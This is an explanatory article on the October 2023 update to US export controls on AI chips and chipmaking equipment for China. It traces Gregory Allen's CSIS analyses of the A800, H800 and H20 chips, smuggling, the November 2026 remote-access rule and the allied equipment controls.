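# Gregory Allen and CSIS on the October 2023 update to US AI chip export controls

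## The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on selling artificial intelligence (AI) chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The update revised rules issued on 7 October 2022. It ended legal sales of the A800 and H800, two processors that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers after the 2022 rules came out. Gregory C. Allen, who then directed the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, was among the most quoted analysts of both sets of rules. He assessed the update in press comments, a long interview and papers on related subjects, while colleagues wrote the two CSIS papers on the update itself.

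### Why chips became a matter of policy

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised processors that work in parallel and exchange results. In 2022 the best of these processors were American designs, and every advanced chip factory depended on American machines. The US government could therefore restrict both the chips and the machines needed to make them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, gave its reasons for the October 2022 rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and model nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that the Chinese state was using AI to monitor its citizens. BIS also faced the practical difficulty that American sellers often cannot tell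 how a product will end up being used, because China's policy of military-civil fusion ties its commercial technology companies closely to its armed forces.

Narrower controls had already failed to keep US chips from the Chinese military. In 2015 the Obama administration barred Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building leading supercomputers with Xeon chips bought through shell companies.

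The October 2022 controls applied to all of China. Anyone selling an advanced AI chip to a buyer there needed a licence, and BIS reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", which made the requirement effectively a ban. The controls also restricted equipment for factories in China that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the restrictions covered the 16- and 14-nanometre generations and anything newer (a smaller number means a more advanced process). They also covered DRAM, which computers use as working memory, at 18 nanometres or less, and NAND, which stores data permanently, with 128 layers or more. American citizens and companies needed a licence even to support advanced chip production in China.

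BIS also applied these limits to foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. A factory in Taiwan that used American machines now needed a licence to make a chip above the threshold for a Chinese customer. BIS also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. These licences are often hard to get.

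### Allen and his reading of the 2022 controls

Allen had joined CSIS only six months earlier, in April 2022, to run its AI governance project. He came from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he had been director of strategy and policy (CSIS 2022). A year later he became director of CSIS's new Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which started with a donation from the Wadhwani Foundation. He still held that post in January 2025 and later became a senior adviser. He announced his departure in April 2026 in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, and CSIS now lists him as a former senior adviser. He has since founded Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, according to *Mr. Gregory Allen*, his speaker's page for the chip industry conference SEMICON Taiwan.

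Allen's best-known paper on the subject, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, was published by CSIS in October 2022, the month of the first controls. He wrote it to answer an objection to earlier restrictions. In September 2022, news broke that Commerce Department letters had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their top AI chips to China. Critics argued that this would help Chinese chip designers, who had never been able to win customers from Nvidia, by giving them the sales they needed to catch up.

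Allen accepted the critics' reasoning, but he argued that they had seen only one part of a four-part policy, and that each of the other parts blocked a way around the chip ban. If China could not buy the best AI chips, it would try to design its own, so the United States cut off the use of American design software for such chips. A Chinese designer might pirate the software, but the foreign direct product rule stopped factories abroad from making the resulting chip. Making it in China would take advanced American equipment, which the controls also blocked. China could try to build the equipment itself, but BIS had restricted the American components for that too.

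The United States had long tried to keep its chip industry two generations ahead of China's. Allen wrote that it was now trying to push Chinese chipmaking below its existing level by cutting factories off from spare parts and technical support. He called this "strangling with an intent to kill". He also expected the Biden administration to hold the chip thresholds fixed, so that the gap between what China could buy and what everyone else could buy would widen each year.

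Allen inferred these aims from how the parts fit together. BIS wrote about limiting China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, intelligence and surveillance, and never mentioned putting an industry out of business. Allen qualified the claim in a late 2023 interview with The Wire China, a magazine on China's economy. He pointed out that his title referred to the *future* of AI, not to crushing China at once. He said the thresholds matched the state of the art of about early 2020 and froze sales at that level.

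The paper praised the policy as well targeted but listed several gaps. No US control depended on who owned a company, so a Chinese cloud firm could buy chips for a data centre in a country such as India and smuggle the surplus into China. Cambricon, a leading Chinese AI chip designer, was not on the Entity List. The controls were American only and would need support from Europe, Japan and South Korea. BIS had received little new money, although enforcement had become much harder.

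CSIS states in its papers that it takes no policy positions and that the conclusions belong solely to the authors, in this case Allen and his colleagues. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, paid for the 2022 paper.

### The 2022 test and Nvidia's answer to it

The first chip test had two conditions, and a chip fell under the ban only if it met both.

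One limit applied to processing performance. BIS multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it was processing, and set the limit at 4,800. A chip could reach that with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Because the formula included bit length, a designer gained nothing by quoting speed at one precision rather than another.

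The other condition was interconnect speed, meaning how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. The limit was 600 gigabytes a second, counting all the chip's connections in both directions except those to its working memory. Allen explained in his 2022 paper that this condition was meant to spare powerful processors that work alone, such as those in games consoles, because only chips meant for networking together in data centres have such fast links.

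Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, narrowly met both thresholds, and the newer H100 far exceeded them. Nvidia then made a version of each for China, the A800 and the H800, which did the arithmetic used in AI training just as fast but had a slower link to other chips. The rules restricted only chips that met both thresholds, so the slower link made these versions legal to export to China.

BIS came to think that the slower link hindered buyers little. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that certain chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Allen similarly told The Wire China that Nvidia was selling chips with state-of-the-art processing power, and that the slower link did not seem to hinder Chinese developers much.

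### The three rules of October 2023

The update consisted of three rules. The first rewrote the chip controls. The second, on chipmaking equipment, added several dozen items to the 2022 list. The third put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List.

The law firm Thompson Hine explained in *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023) that the 13 were two companies and their subsidiaries. Judging by the names in the rule, the two appear to be Biren and Moore Threads, which design graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI training runs. BIS was acting against possible replacements for Nvidia. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to the listed firms. Emily Benson wrote in CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* that chip factories outside both China and the United States would therefore need a licence to supply them.

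The 2022 licence requirement for chips had covered China and Macau. The 2023 rule also extended it to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because BIS feared that chips were reaching China through them. For the first time, BIS also tied a control to the location of a buyer's headquarters. In examples given by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET), BIS would probably refuse a licence to sell H100s to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but approve one for a French cloud company's subsidiary there.

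The October 2023 update requires chip factories to investigate before making a chip if the customer's design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside an AI processor. Factories lack the technology to check a design file against the performance thresholds and rely largely on what the customer tells them, but they can at least see the transistor count.

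### The new chip test, with numbers

BIS dropped interconnect speed altogether. The new test uses two quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) is nearly the same measure as in 2022, with a clearer formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bit length)

The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. That area includes only processing silicon with the three-dimensional transistors used from roughly the 16-nanometre generation onward.

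For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the thresholds are these:

| Treatment | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence needed, refusal expected for China | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence needed, refusal expected for China | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Grey zone | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Grey zone | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

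A chip in either of the first two rows needs a full licence even if it also fits a later row. (The explainer by William Reinsch and two colleagues, CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), misprints the upper density limit in the third row as 2.92.)

Nvidia rates the A100 and A800 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Their TPP is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992. Each has a silicon area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. The fastest versions of the H100 and H800 perform about 989.5 trillion such operations per second and have an area of 814 square millimetres. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but the rule disregards it.

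| Chip | Link to other Nvidia chips (gigabytes a second) | TPP | Performance density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | banned | banned |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | legal | banned |
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | banned | banned |
| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | legal | banned |

The link speeds exclude the ordinary connection to the host computer, which adds 64 gigabytes a second for the A100 and A800 and 128 for the H100 and H800. Including it brings the A800 to 464 and the H800 to 528, both still under the limit of 600. The October 2023 rule dropped the link-speed test. Each China version has the same TPP and density as its original, so it fails the 2023 tests for both.

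The A800 narrowly exceeds the limits. If the same silicon ran 4 percent slower, its TPP would be about 4,792 and its density about 5.80, which would put it in the grey zone. The H800 has more than three times the permitted TPP, so a small cut in speed would not have brought it under the limit.

The test includes density because companies could evade a limit on TPP alone by selling more, smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 design into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But its area would shrink in the same proportion, so its density would stay at 19.4 and it would still be banned. A piece would have to be about a tenth of the original, with a TPP of 1,583, to fall below the floor of 1,600. Mounting ten such pieces on one circuit board would not avoid the ban because, as CSET explained, the calculation applies to the whole board.

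BIS could instead have only lowered the TPP limit to 1,600, but according to CSET, this would have covered old data-centre chips and gaming chips that nobody in government wanted to restrict. Nvidia's V100 from 2017, for example, has a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 815 square millimetres. Its density is therefore about 2.5, and the chip control does not cover it.

Gaming chips have a separate exemption. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt from the test if its TPP is below 4,800. Above that level, it falls into the grey zone instead of being banned, as Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card does.

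A company selling a grey-zone chip to China must notify BIS before an order's first shipment and wait 25 calendar days while BIS and other agencies review the sale. If they don't object, the sale can go ahead. CSET noted that the standard for this review was unknown, which gave BIS wide discretion over chips just below the ban's thresholds. Nvidia had new chips for China, including the H20, ready to announce before the end of the year.

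## Whether the new thresholds closed the loophole

In December 2023, Allen told The Wire China that the Commerce Department "did a lot to plug the hole" with the new chip rule. BIS closed the loophole in the narrow sense that the update ended legal sales of the A800 and H800. But Nvidia could still design another chip, the H20, to fit under the limits, and Allen was mistaken about how much power the rule gave BIS over it. Chinese developers could also get comparable computing power in other ways. They used chips they had already bought, obtained smuggled ones and rented others abroad. BIS did not restrict large-scale renting until November 2026.

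### Why the slower link mattered so little

Shortly before the update, Allen published *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a CSIS report on Huawei's new smartphone and what it meant for export controls. He wrote that training large models on the A800 or H800 reportedly reduced performance by 10 to 30 percent compared with the original chips. If performance here means speed, a company would need 11 to 43 percent more chips to finish the same job in the same time. Allen thought Chinese companies could bear this because they had government subsidies and a protected home market.

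Because the slower link between chips was such a small drawback for buyers, processing power alone had to be enough to trigger the ban, as it has been since October 2023.

One argument for keeping the 2022 test was that its limit on link speed might begin to hurt Chinese developers without any change in the rules, because Allen's industry sources expected the performance penalty to grow over time. But Allen saw that a growing penalty could backfire. If the slow link ever hurt Chinese developers more than an outdated manufacturing process did, they would be better off with Chinese chips, whose designers could ignore the American limit.

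Engineers may also have been able to limit the penalty from slow links between chips. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model, Allen analysed the lab's success in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He cited the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who had pointed out that many of DeepSeek's technical improvements were ideal for getting the most out of chips with slow links.

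### The year of legal sales

Allen's paper on DeepSeek also explains how the loophole came about. According to his government sources, the officials behind the 2022 rule expected Chinese customers to fall back on the much older V100. They assumed Nvidia would need several years to develop a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits.

They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Manufacturing defects are common in advanced chips, so Nvidia builds in spare capacity and tiny electrical fuses, which it can blow to switch off a faulty part. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links and sold the result as the A800. The H800 required some minor redesign.

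Former officials told Allen that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but BIS did not change the thresholds until October 2023. In the year to 31 October 2023, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, though this included chips that few customers used for AI. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had enough A800s and H800s for the next several years. Allen thought this stockpiling partly answered chipmakers' complaints about lost revenue, since they had made some of those sales early.

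A ban on sales does not affect chips that buyers already have, and DeepSeek showed how much those chips could do. It reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. These figures exclude the experiments that led up to the run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 10,000 H800s, enough to complete the run in less than 12 days of uninterrupted use.

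Allen attributed DeepSeek's success largely to the delayed effect of the 2022 rule, whose flaws BIS had "partially remedied" in October 2023. He thought commentators who took that success as proof that the export controls had failed were partly right, but he rejected the further claim that DeepSeek had made large numbers of chips unnecessary. Developers had been getting more out of each chip for years, and DeepSeek's gains were in line with that trend. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that better algorithms and model designs were improving performance about threefold a year, on top of a 4.6-fold annual growth in computing resources. AI companies used such gains to build more capable models, so having more chips was still an advantage.

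The timing fits Allen's explanation, since V3 ran on chips that Nvidia had sold before the ban. But DeepSeek probably also used chips sold after the ban, because by then Nvidia was selling the H20 in China.

### The H20

Nvidia announced new chips for China after the update, most importantly the H20. Some analysts had expected the update to end special chips for China. Rhodium Group, a research firm, saw it as a signal to chip designers: "don't even bother" developing high-performance chips for the Chinese market, because the rules would eventually cover them. SemiAnalysis called the rule "incredibly strict". It covered Nvidia's L40S, which many of the company's suppliers in Taiwan had expected to ship to China once the A800 and H800 were banned.

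Allen told The Wire China that the H20 had the best performance possible within the grey zone, where BIS can review a sale and block it. He suggested that BIS might let a Chinese university buy a few hundred but stop the internet company Baidu from buying thousands.

The numbers show that he was wrong about this. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the chip has the same silicon area as the H100, 814 square millimetres:

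TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.91

The H20 was just outside the grey zone, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS before selling it. A data-centre chip with the H20's density of 2.91 enters the grey zone only if its TPP is at least 2,400. The H20's TPP was 2,368, which is 1.3 percent too low. At that TPP, it would have needed a density of at least 3.2. In 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, also described the H20 as mostly exempt from the controls.

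BIS had another way to block the H20. An existing end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with an item, barred exporters from supplying even chips like the H20 for a supercomputer in China. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one data centre would reach the supercomputer threshold. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, and would have needed around 500 separate data centres to stay below the threshold.

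IFP urged BIS to stop the shipments. Shortly afterwards, in April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government was applying the supercomputer restriction to the H20, so sales to China now needed a licence. Allen was right that Washington could block the chip, but it used the supercomputer restriction to do so, not the grey zone. Without the grey zone's automatic notifications, BIS had to act on its own initiative, and by then China already had roughly a million H20s.

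The Wire China asked Allen whether the government was playing whack-a-mole with Nvidia. He replied that even if BIS let the new chips through, they would be worse than the ones Nvidia had sold before, which still put China at a disadvantage. His point holds for training, since the H20 has only 15 percent of the H800's TPP and a buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H800. Large orders can make up for some of this. The 1.3 million H20s on order had the same combined TPP as about 194,000 H800s, although so many weaker chips are harder to use together.

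Allen's argument is weaker for inference, the running of a model after training. According to IFP, the H20 is 20 percent faster than the banned H100 at this work. BIS had based its test on arithmetic and left out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal in inference. The omission seemed small in 2023, when inference played little part in developing the best models. It became important once developers began using inference to produce training data and built models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which give better answers when they compute for longer. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the test.

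The Trump administration reversed course in July 2025 and decided to allow H20 sales again. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says*, Allen objected on a CSIS podcast, arguing that "all the best Chinese AI companies say: buying H20s would help" and adding that selling computers to the Soviet space programme had been illegal during the Cold War. This is consistent with what he had said in 2023. The H20 was a step down from the H800 but much better for Chinese developers than nothing.

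Nvidia and other American companies argued that they needed the revenue from China for research, and that controls would drive customers to other suppliers. Allen answered that Beijing meant to replace Nvidia in any case. In 2020, before the US restricted Nvidia's chips, the Chinese government gave its industry three years to stop using foreign technology.

The buyers' statements are good evidence that the chips were useful to them. DeepSeek's chief executive had also said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. It is harder to know whether withholding the H20 would have slowed Chinese AI more than it helped Huawei win customers. The administration later also approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

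### Smuggled chips

The update also gave Chinese buyers a stronger reason to smuggle. Allen cited reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were legal, which he attributed to the legal chips being good enough.

In October 2023, Allen's colleagues at CSIS wrote that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory and some smaller businesses had already obtained restricted chips through smuggling. They estimated that there were 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips in China, but did not say how many had been smuggled and how many had been bought before the ban.

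SemiAnalysis's estimate of the chips DeepSeek and High-Flyer held in early 2025 gives a rough comparison of the sources of supply. The last column below is the number of chips multiplied by the TPP per chip, as a rounded share of the total.

| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to sell to China | Share of total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until 2022 | 11% |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 | 36% |
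| H20 | 30,000 | yes, at the time of the estimate | 16% |
| H100 | 10,000 | never | 36% |

If the estimate is right, H20s made up half of the chips but supplied only about a sixth of the processing power. The H100s, which no one could legally sell to China, supplied more than a third of it.

Allen left open whether DeepSeek had H100s. He noted that it would have good reason to hide them, since admitting to them would mean admitting that it broke US law. But the design of its models strongly suggested that it did use many H800s. He concluded that export controls could help the United States stay ahead only if the country prevented large-scale smuggling and kept Huawei from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. Even then, he expected the controls only to slow China's efforts.

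### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can also use a banned chip without importing it. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, can buy the chip and rent out time on it over the internet. The October 2023 update restricted sales of chips to Chinese-owned data centres abroad, but Chinese companies could still rent from foreign owners.

Within days, Allen's colleagues identified the lack of limits on renting computing power as the update's main omission. The Chinese speech-recognition company iFlytek, on the Entity List since 2019, had already rented A100s. BIS expressed concern about the problem in the update and asked for public comments, but did not restrict the practice for another three years. By then, Chinese companies dominated the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia, according to the economist Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by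 US chip controls* (2026).

BIS filed the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS decides on these licences case by case. Recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt.

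The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s. Garcia Herrero considers this low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. But a Chinese company that rented 757 H800s, just under the limit, could still repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months.

Splitting the work between several sites does not necessarily avoid the limit. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together data centres that share resources over a network. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

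The rule also targets smuggling. BIS now requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter files reports. None of these five countries was among the 43 that BIS added in 2023. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

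Rental prices for Nvidia's newer B300 chip soon fell, and Asian data centres began looking for American customers, Stan (2026) reported on 25 November in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). One would expect this if Chinese customers had been a large part of the market, but it is too early to say how much computing power they will lose. That will depend largely on whether exporters and data centres can identify their real customers, since a Chinese company can rent through an intermediary.

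## Allen's case against partial controls on chipmaking equipment

Limits on buying, smuggling or renting American chips will matter much less if Chinese factories can make good AI chips in large numbers. Allen thought the United States had handled chipmaking equipment badly, because its threats had pushed China to replace American suppliers while its rules still let Chinese factories buy most of the machines they needed. The October 2023 update tightened the equipment controls, but they still depended heavily on what sellers knew about their customers and on what other governments would restrict.

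### Two policies that make sense and one that does not

Allen told The Wire China that two opposite policies would each be coherent. The United States could sell China nearly everything, so that American companies earned as much as possible and spent the profits on staying ahead. Or it could sell China almost nothing, denying Chinese companies the tools to replace American suppliers. He saw no sense in continuing to signal an intent to hold China back while still selling it those tools, because China would then have both a reason to drop its American suppliers and the means to do it. He called this "the worst of all possible worlds" and said the October 2022 controls had worked this way in practice, and the Trump administration's earlier controls even more so.

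Allen's argument depends on China reacting more to the threat than to the amount the United States actually withholds. If Beijing responded less strongly to partial controls, they would have smaller drawbacks than full ones and might be a sensible compromise. The argument also depends on partial controls achieving little, which Allen did not quite believe. In his CSIS report on Huawei, he wrote that the controls appeared to have kept China from making chips beyond 7 nanometres at a competitive cost, and beyond 5 nanometres at all. "Worst" was therefore an exaggeration, since he was describing a policy with serious drawbacks and some benefit.

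The argument also does not show which of the two coherent policies is better. To justify preferring strict controls, Allen also had to claim that China would try to replace American suppliers whatever Washington did. He and his critics disagree mostly about that claim.

### Why SMIC's plants kept running

Allen thought the October 2022 controls were meant to degrade Chinese chipmaking, not just slow it, by withholding spare parts and servicing. The main target was Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips.

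On 29 August 2023, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Earlier that year, in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, Allen had listed SMIC among the companies that the controls had set back by years. After the launch, he wrote that SMIC's best technology had advanced.

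The phone was an imperfect test of the 2022 controls because SMIC had the necessary machines before the controls came out, and had been selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022 at the latest. But the phone undermined the assumption that SMIC's advanced production would falter without American support.

Allen gave several reasons why it had not. SMIC had bought machines long before it needed them and may have stockpiled parts too. Industry sources told him that South Korean companies were supplying spare parts, maintaining American machines and training Chinese staff. A seller can easily find out which factory houses a huge machine, but parts are hard to trace because a distributor in China can pass them on without the maker's knowledge.

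Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, still expected the lack of parts to force SMIC to cut back. Allen thought this could work only if South Korea joined the controls and distributors stopped diverting parts. He doubted that even a complete ban on American sales to SMIC would close its advanced plants. He thought the one clear way to close them was for the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to restrict many products at once, especially raw materials, for all of China and without warning.

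The controls did degrade another company's technology, at least for a time. In December 2022, the US government put Yangtze Memory Technologies Corporation (YMTC), China's most advanced maker of flash memory, on the Entity List under a near-total export ban. YMTC had to abandon a planned 232-layer memory chip. By autumn 2023, however, the press reported that it was preparing to restart advanced production with the help of subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, and improved Chinese machines.

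### How much SMIC could make

SMIC made its advanced chips at two plants in Shanghai. One industry source told Allen that the plants could together process 35,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month, and that about a third of this capacity went to 7-nanometre production. Other sources put SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, at roughly 50 percent. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, had reached 76 percent with its early 7-nanometre production in 2017. Allen's sources expected SMIC's capacity to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. He named none of these sources, and some may have had a commercial interest in how Washington rewrote its rules.

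The figures are at least consistent with Huawei's plans. A third of 35,000 wafers a month is 140,000 a year. If each wafer holds 550 phone chips, which is Allen's figure, and half of them work, SMIC could supply chips for 38.5 million phones a year. Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chips in 2023. Analysts reported that it hoped to sell 60 million in 2024, but SMIC would have had to expand or improve its yield to supply that many.

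Allen's estimate for AI chips is harder to accept. He wrote that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million a year, even at low yields, if it devoted 35,000 wafers a month to them. That would require about 24 working chips per wafer. According to Rhodium Group, only 66 chips the size of Nvidia's A100 fit on a wafer, so more than a third would have to work. But an A100 is about as large as eight phone chips. If each of those eight areas had an even chance of being faulty, and the faults were independent, only 1 A100-sized chip in 256 would have none. SMIC would then get about 108,000 faultless chips a year. The real number would be higher, because designers include spare circuits and faults tend to cluster, but 10 million looks very optimistic.

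Chinese purchases of foreign equipment are better documented. The Financial Times found in Chinese customs data that imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan, whose own controls were just taking effect. The figures leave out components and spare parts.

### Why end-use controls leak

In October 2022, BIS banned exports of a small group of machines to all of China. For most other equipment, it relied on an end-use control. Sellers needed a licence if they knew a machine would help make advanced chips, or if they knew a plant made chips but didn't know what kind. They could still supply a factory they believed made only older chips.

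The same machines can often make both older and more advanced chips. Allen's industry sources said that chipmakers can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment when they move from 14-nanometre chips to the next generation. An earlier rule had failed for this reason. When the Trump administration put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, it told officials to refuse equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres or less. Very little equipment fitted that description, and exporters pointed this out in their applications. According to Reuters, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences to supply SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion, between November 2020 and April 2021.

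SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of ordering machines for 28-nanometre production and using them to make 7-nanometre chips. Allen's sources gave conflicting accounts. One called illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant". Others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts. Some also said SMIC bought American equipment through shell companies, in which case a deceived seller would have broken no law. Allen had no proof and asked the government to investigate.

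A member of the public had similarly warned BIS that Chinese factories might resell equipment to military producers and that Washington could not control machines after delivery. BIS replied that such transfers already needed permission and that exporters usually keep staff on site to help run the equipment. Those staff may deter a factory from moving a large machine, but they do much less to stop distributors from reselling spare parts.

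More simply, SMIC could also buy equipment from countries that had not yet restricted sales. One of Allen's sources described Japanese toolmakers as "gorging themselves on Chinese revenue" while American companies withdrew.

### The October 2023 equipment rule

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) partly replaced end-use controls with a fixed list, adding machines for etching, depositing and cleaning the very fine structures in advanced chips. A company now needs a licence to send a listed machine to any buyer in China, whatever it knows about the buyer's plans. BIS reviews applications case by case when the intended use would not itself have required a licence.

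BIS also continued to restrict supplies to China's own equipment makers to keep them from building replacements for the American machines. Allen had called for tighter limits of this kind in his Huawei report, and he wanted them to apply to allied companies too.

He considered the change to controls on lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto wafers with light, the most important. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and it has never sold one to China. Its older "immersion" machines use deep ultraviolet light, but a factory can make 7-nanometre chips with them by splitting a pattern into parts and exposing the wafer several times. The exposures must line up almost perfectly, so the US and Dutch governments based their limits on how precisely a machine positions the wafer. The Dutch controls covered machines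 with errors of up to 1.5 nanometres. BIS extended its limit to 2.4 nanometres, which according to Rhodium added machines two generations older.

American rules previously did not apply to ASML's machines if less than 25 percent of their content was American (Bits&Chips 2023). BIS reduced this threshold to zero for the immersion machines that the Dutch had left out. The zero threshold applies only to machines for making or developing advanced chips, and it stops applying if the exporting country adopts an equivalent control.

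Allen told The Wire China that the new standard "effectively blocks" Dutch sales of immersion machines. He said it would make it harder for SMIC to expand its 7-nanometre capacity two-, three- or tenfold, but would not shut SMIC's existing plant. But ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that one of the affected models was off limits only to "a handful of fabs" (chip factories) and that most of ASML's Chinese customers did not need a licence, as Export Compliance Daily (2023) reported.

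Allen's wording was therefore too strong. SMIC could still order the machine for a plant that made older chips, and ASML would have to judge whether SMIC would keep using it for that purpose. The lithography rule was another end-use control and had the same weakness that Allen had identified in the 2022 version.

### What the allies could do

Under the rule, BIS also began letting Americans employed by companies from closely allied countries support advanced production in China, partly because it expected those countries to have suitable controls of their own. But their controls were narrower than US controls. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that Japan required licences for 23 types of technology and had no equivalent of the Entity List.

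Allen was particularly concerned that Japan and the Netherlands had no counterpart to the foreign direct product rule or to the American limits on what citizens may do abroad. Without such rules, Japanese and Dutch companies could sell through foreign subsidiaries. He pointed to Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, after which Japanese suppliers moved some production there and kept selling legally. In his Huawei report, he recommended bringing South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole European Union into the controls.

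Allen returned to the problem in March 2025 with *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston 2025), which compared the allies' powers to restrict listed goods, particular buyers, particular uses, and services. More than a year later, Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, were still urging Washington to rally its partners.

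### Do controls make China self-sufficient?

Critics say strict equipment controls leave American companies with less money for research and push China towards self-sufficiency, much as Nvidia said of chip controls. Companies made part of this case to BIS before the update, arguing that controls imposed by the United States alone encourage foreign firms to "design out" American products. BIS answered that it had narrowed its restrictions and made the transition easier for companies from allied countries.

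Five days before the update, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the financial argument in *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (2023). It argued that each dollar of sales in China gives American companies more to spend on innovation and leaves their Chinese rivals with less. A self-sufficient China would also be less vulnerable to American pressure in a military crisis.

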